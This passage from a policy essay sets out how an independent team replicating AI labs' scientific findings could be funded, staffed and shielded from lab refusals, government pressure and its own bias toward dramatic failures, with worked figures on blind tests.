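The central pool can accept money from labs. A compulsory levy would work well, because no lab could reduce its payment after a bad verdict. Voluntary donations are riskier, so the charter should cap each donor's share and require several years' notice before a donor leaves.

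The cooling-off period would make recruiting harder. A programmer who gives up a year of work at an AI lab will want something in return, and a long ban might leave the team with only people the labs wouldn't hire anyway. Limiting the ban to labs whose findings the programmer has judged would reduce the problem, and the team could pay anyone who has to turn down a job part of the salary they lose.

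### A lab that refuses access

If a lab declines to sign the charter, the team could still test whatever it can with public data, such as whether the enzyme's repeats appear in published genomes. It should record anything it can't test as unverified and list what it asked the lab for. Labs sometimes have good reasons to refuse, for instance if the records explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. An arbiter could read the records at the lab and decide whether the reason is genuine.

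The team must also ensure that labs don't look better by refusing checks. Suppose one lab opens its records for 20 findings and 4 fail. Another allows checks on only 5 of its 20, and 1 fails. A newspaper that counted only failures would rank the secretive lab higher. The team should therefore publish how many of each lab's findings held up, failed and could not be checked. Those figures would be 16, 4 and 0 for the first lab, and 4, 1 and 15 for the second.

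Publishing the numbers puts pressure on a lab only if somebody acts on them. Journals could refuse papers without the necessary records, and drug companies could refuse to license findings that the team couldn't verify. If nobody does this, a large lab could probably ignore the charter for years.

### A government that wants a favourable verdict

A government that has invested in a national AI company might want the company's new drug to pass. It could threaten the replication team's budget or influence who judges the drug, much as the organisers of Team B selected members with similar views. Assigning judges at random helps only if the government doesn't control the list of candidates, so scientific academies in several countries should compile it.

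The government could also try to overrule the report. Under India's audit rules, when an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, although this requires written reasons and a senior official's approval, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. A replication charter should let officials publish an objection next to the team's report but not replace it.

No charter can stop a government from closing a team or changing the law, but the team can at least make interference visible by giving its plan and data to a partner abroad before anyone knows the result. If the report never appears, the partner can publish the data and say that the report is missing.

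### A team that needs dramatic failures

A team with no ties to any lab can still be biased by its need for attention and funding. Donors and journalists may lose interest in an organisation that mostly confirms findings, which could give its director a financial reason to favour reports that refute them.

Suppose a team checks 100 findings, 30 of them wrong, and catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. If it also wrongly fails 5 percent of the sound ones, it will report about 22 failures. If it becomes more aggressive and wrongly fails 20 percent of the sound ones, it will report 32. The number of reported failures rises by about half, even though the team has caught no more errors.

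The blind tests recommended earlier for staff can expose this. If outsiders slip 20 sound papers into the team's work, a careful team will wrongly fail one on average, and four or more only about 2 percent of the time. The aggressive team will wrongly fail four on average, so starting an inquiry at four or more wrongful failures would catch it in about 59 percent of tests. Two rounds a year would raise the chance of catching it to 83 percent. The test works best for desk checks, because repeating 20 sound experiments in a laboratory is expensive.

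Whoever decides whether to renew the team's funding should see these results before seeing how many findings the team overturned. They should not work for the team's main donor, who may have announced the dramatic failures and may not want to learn that some were false alarms.
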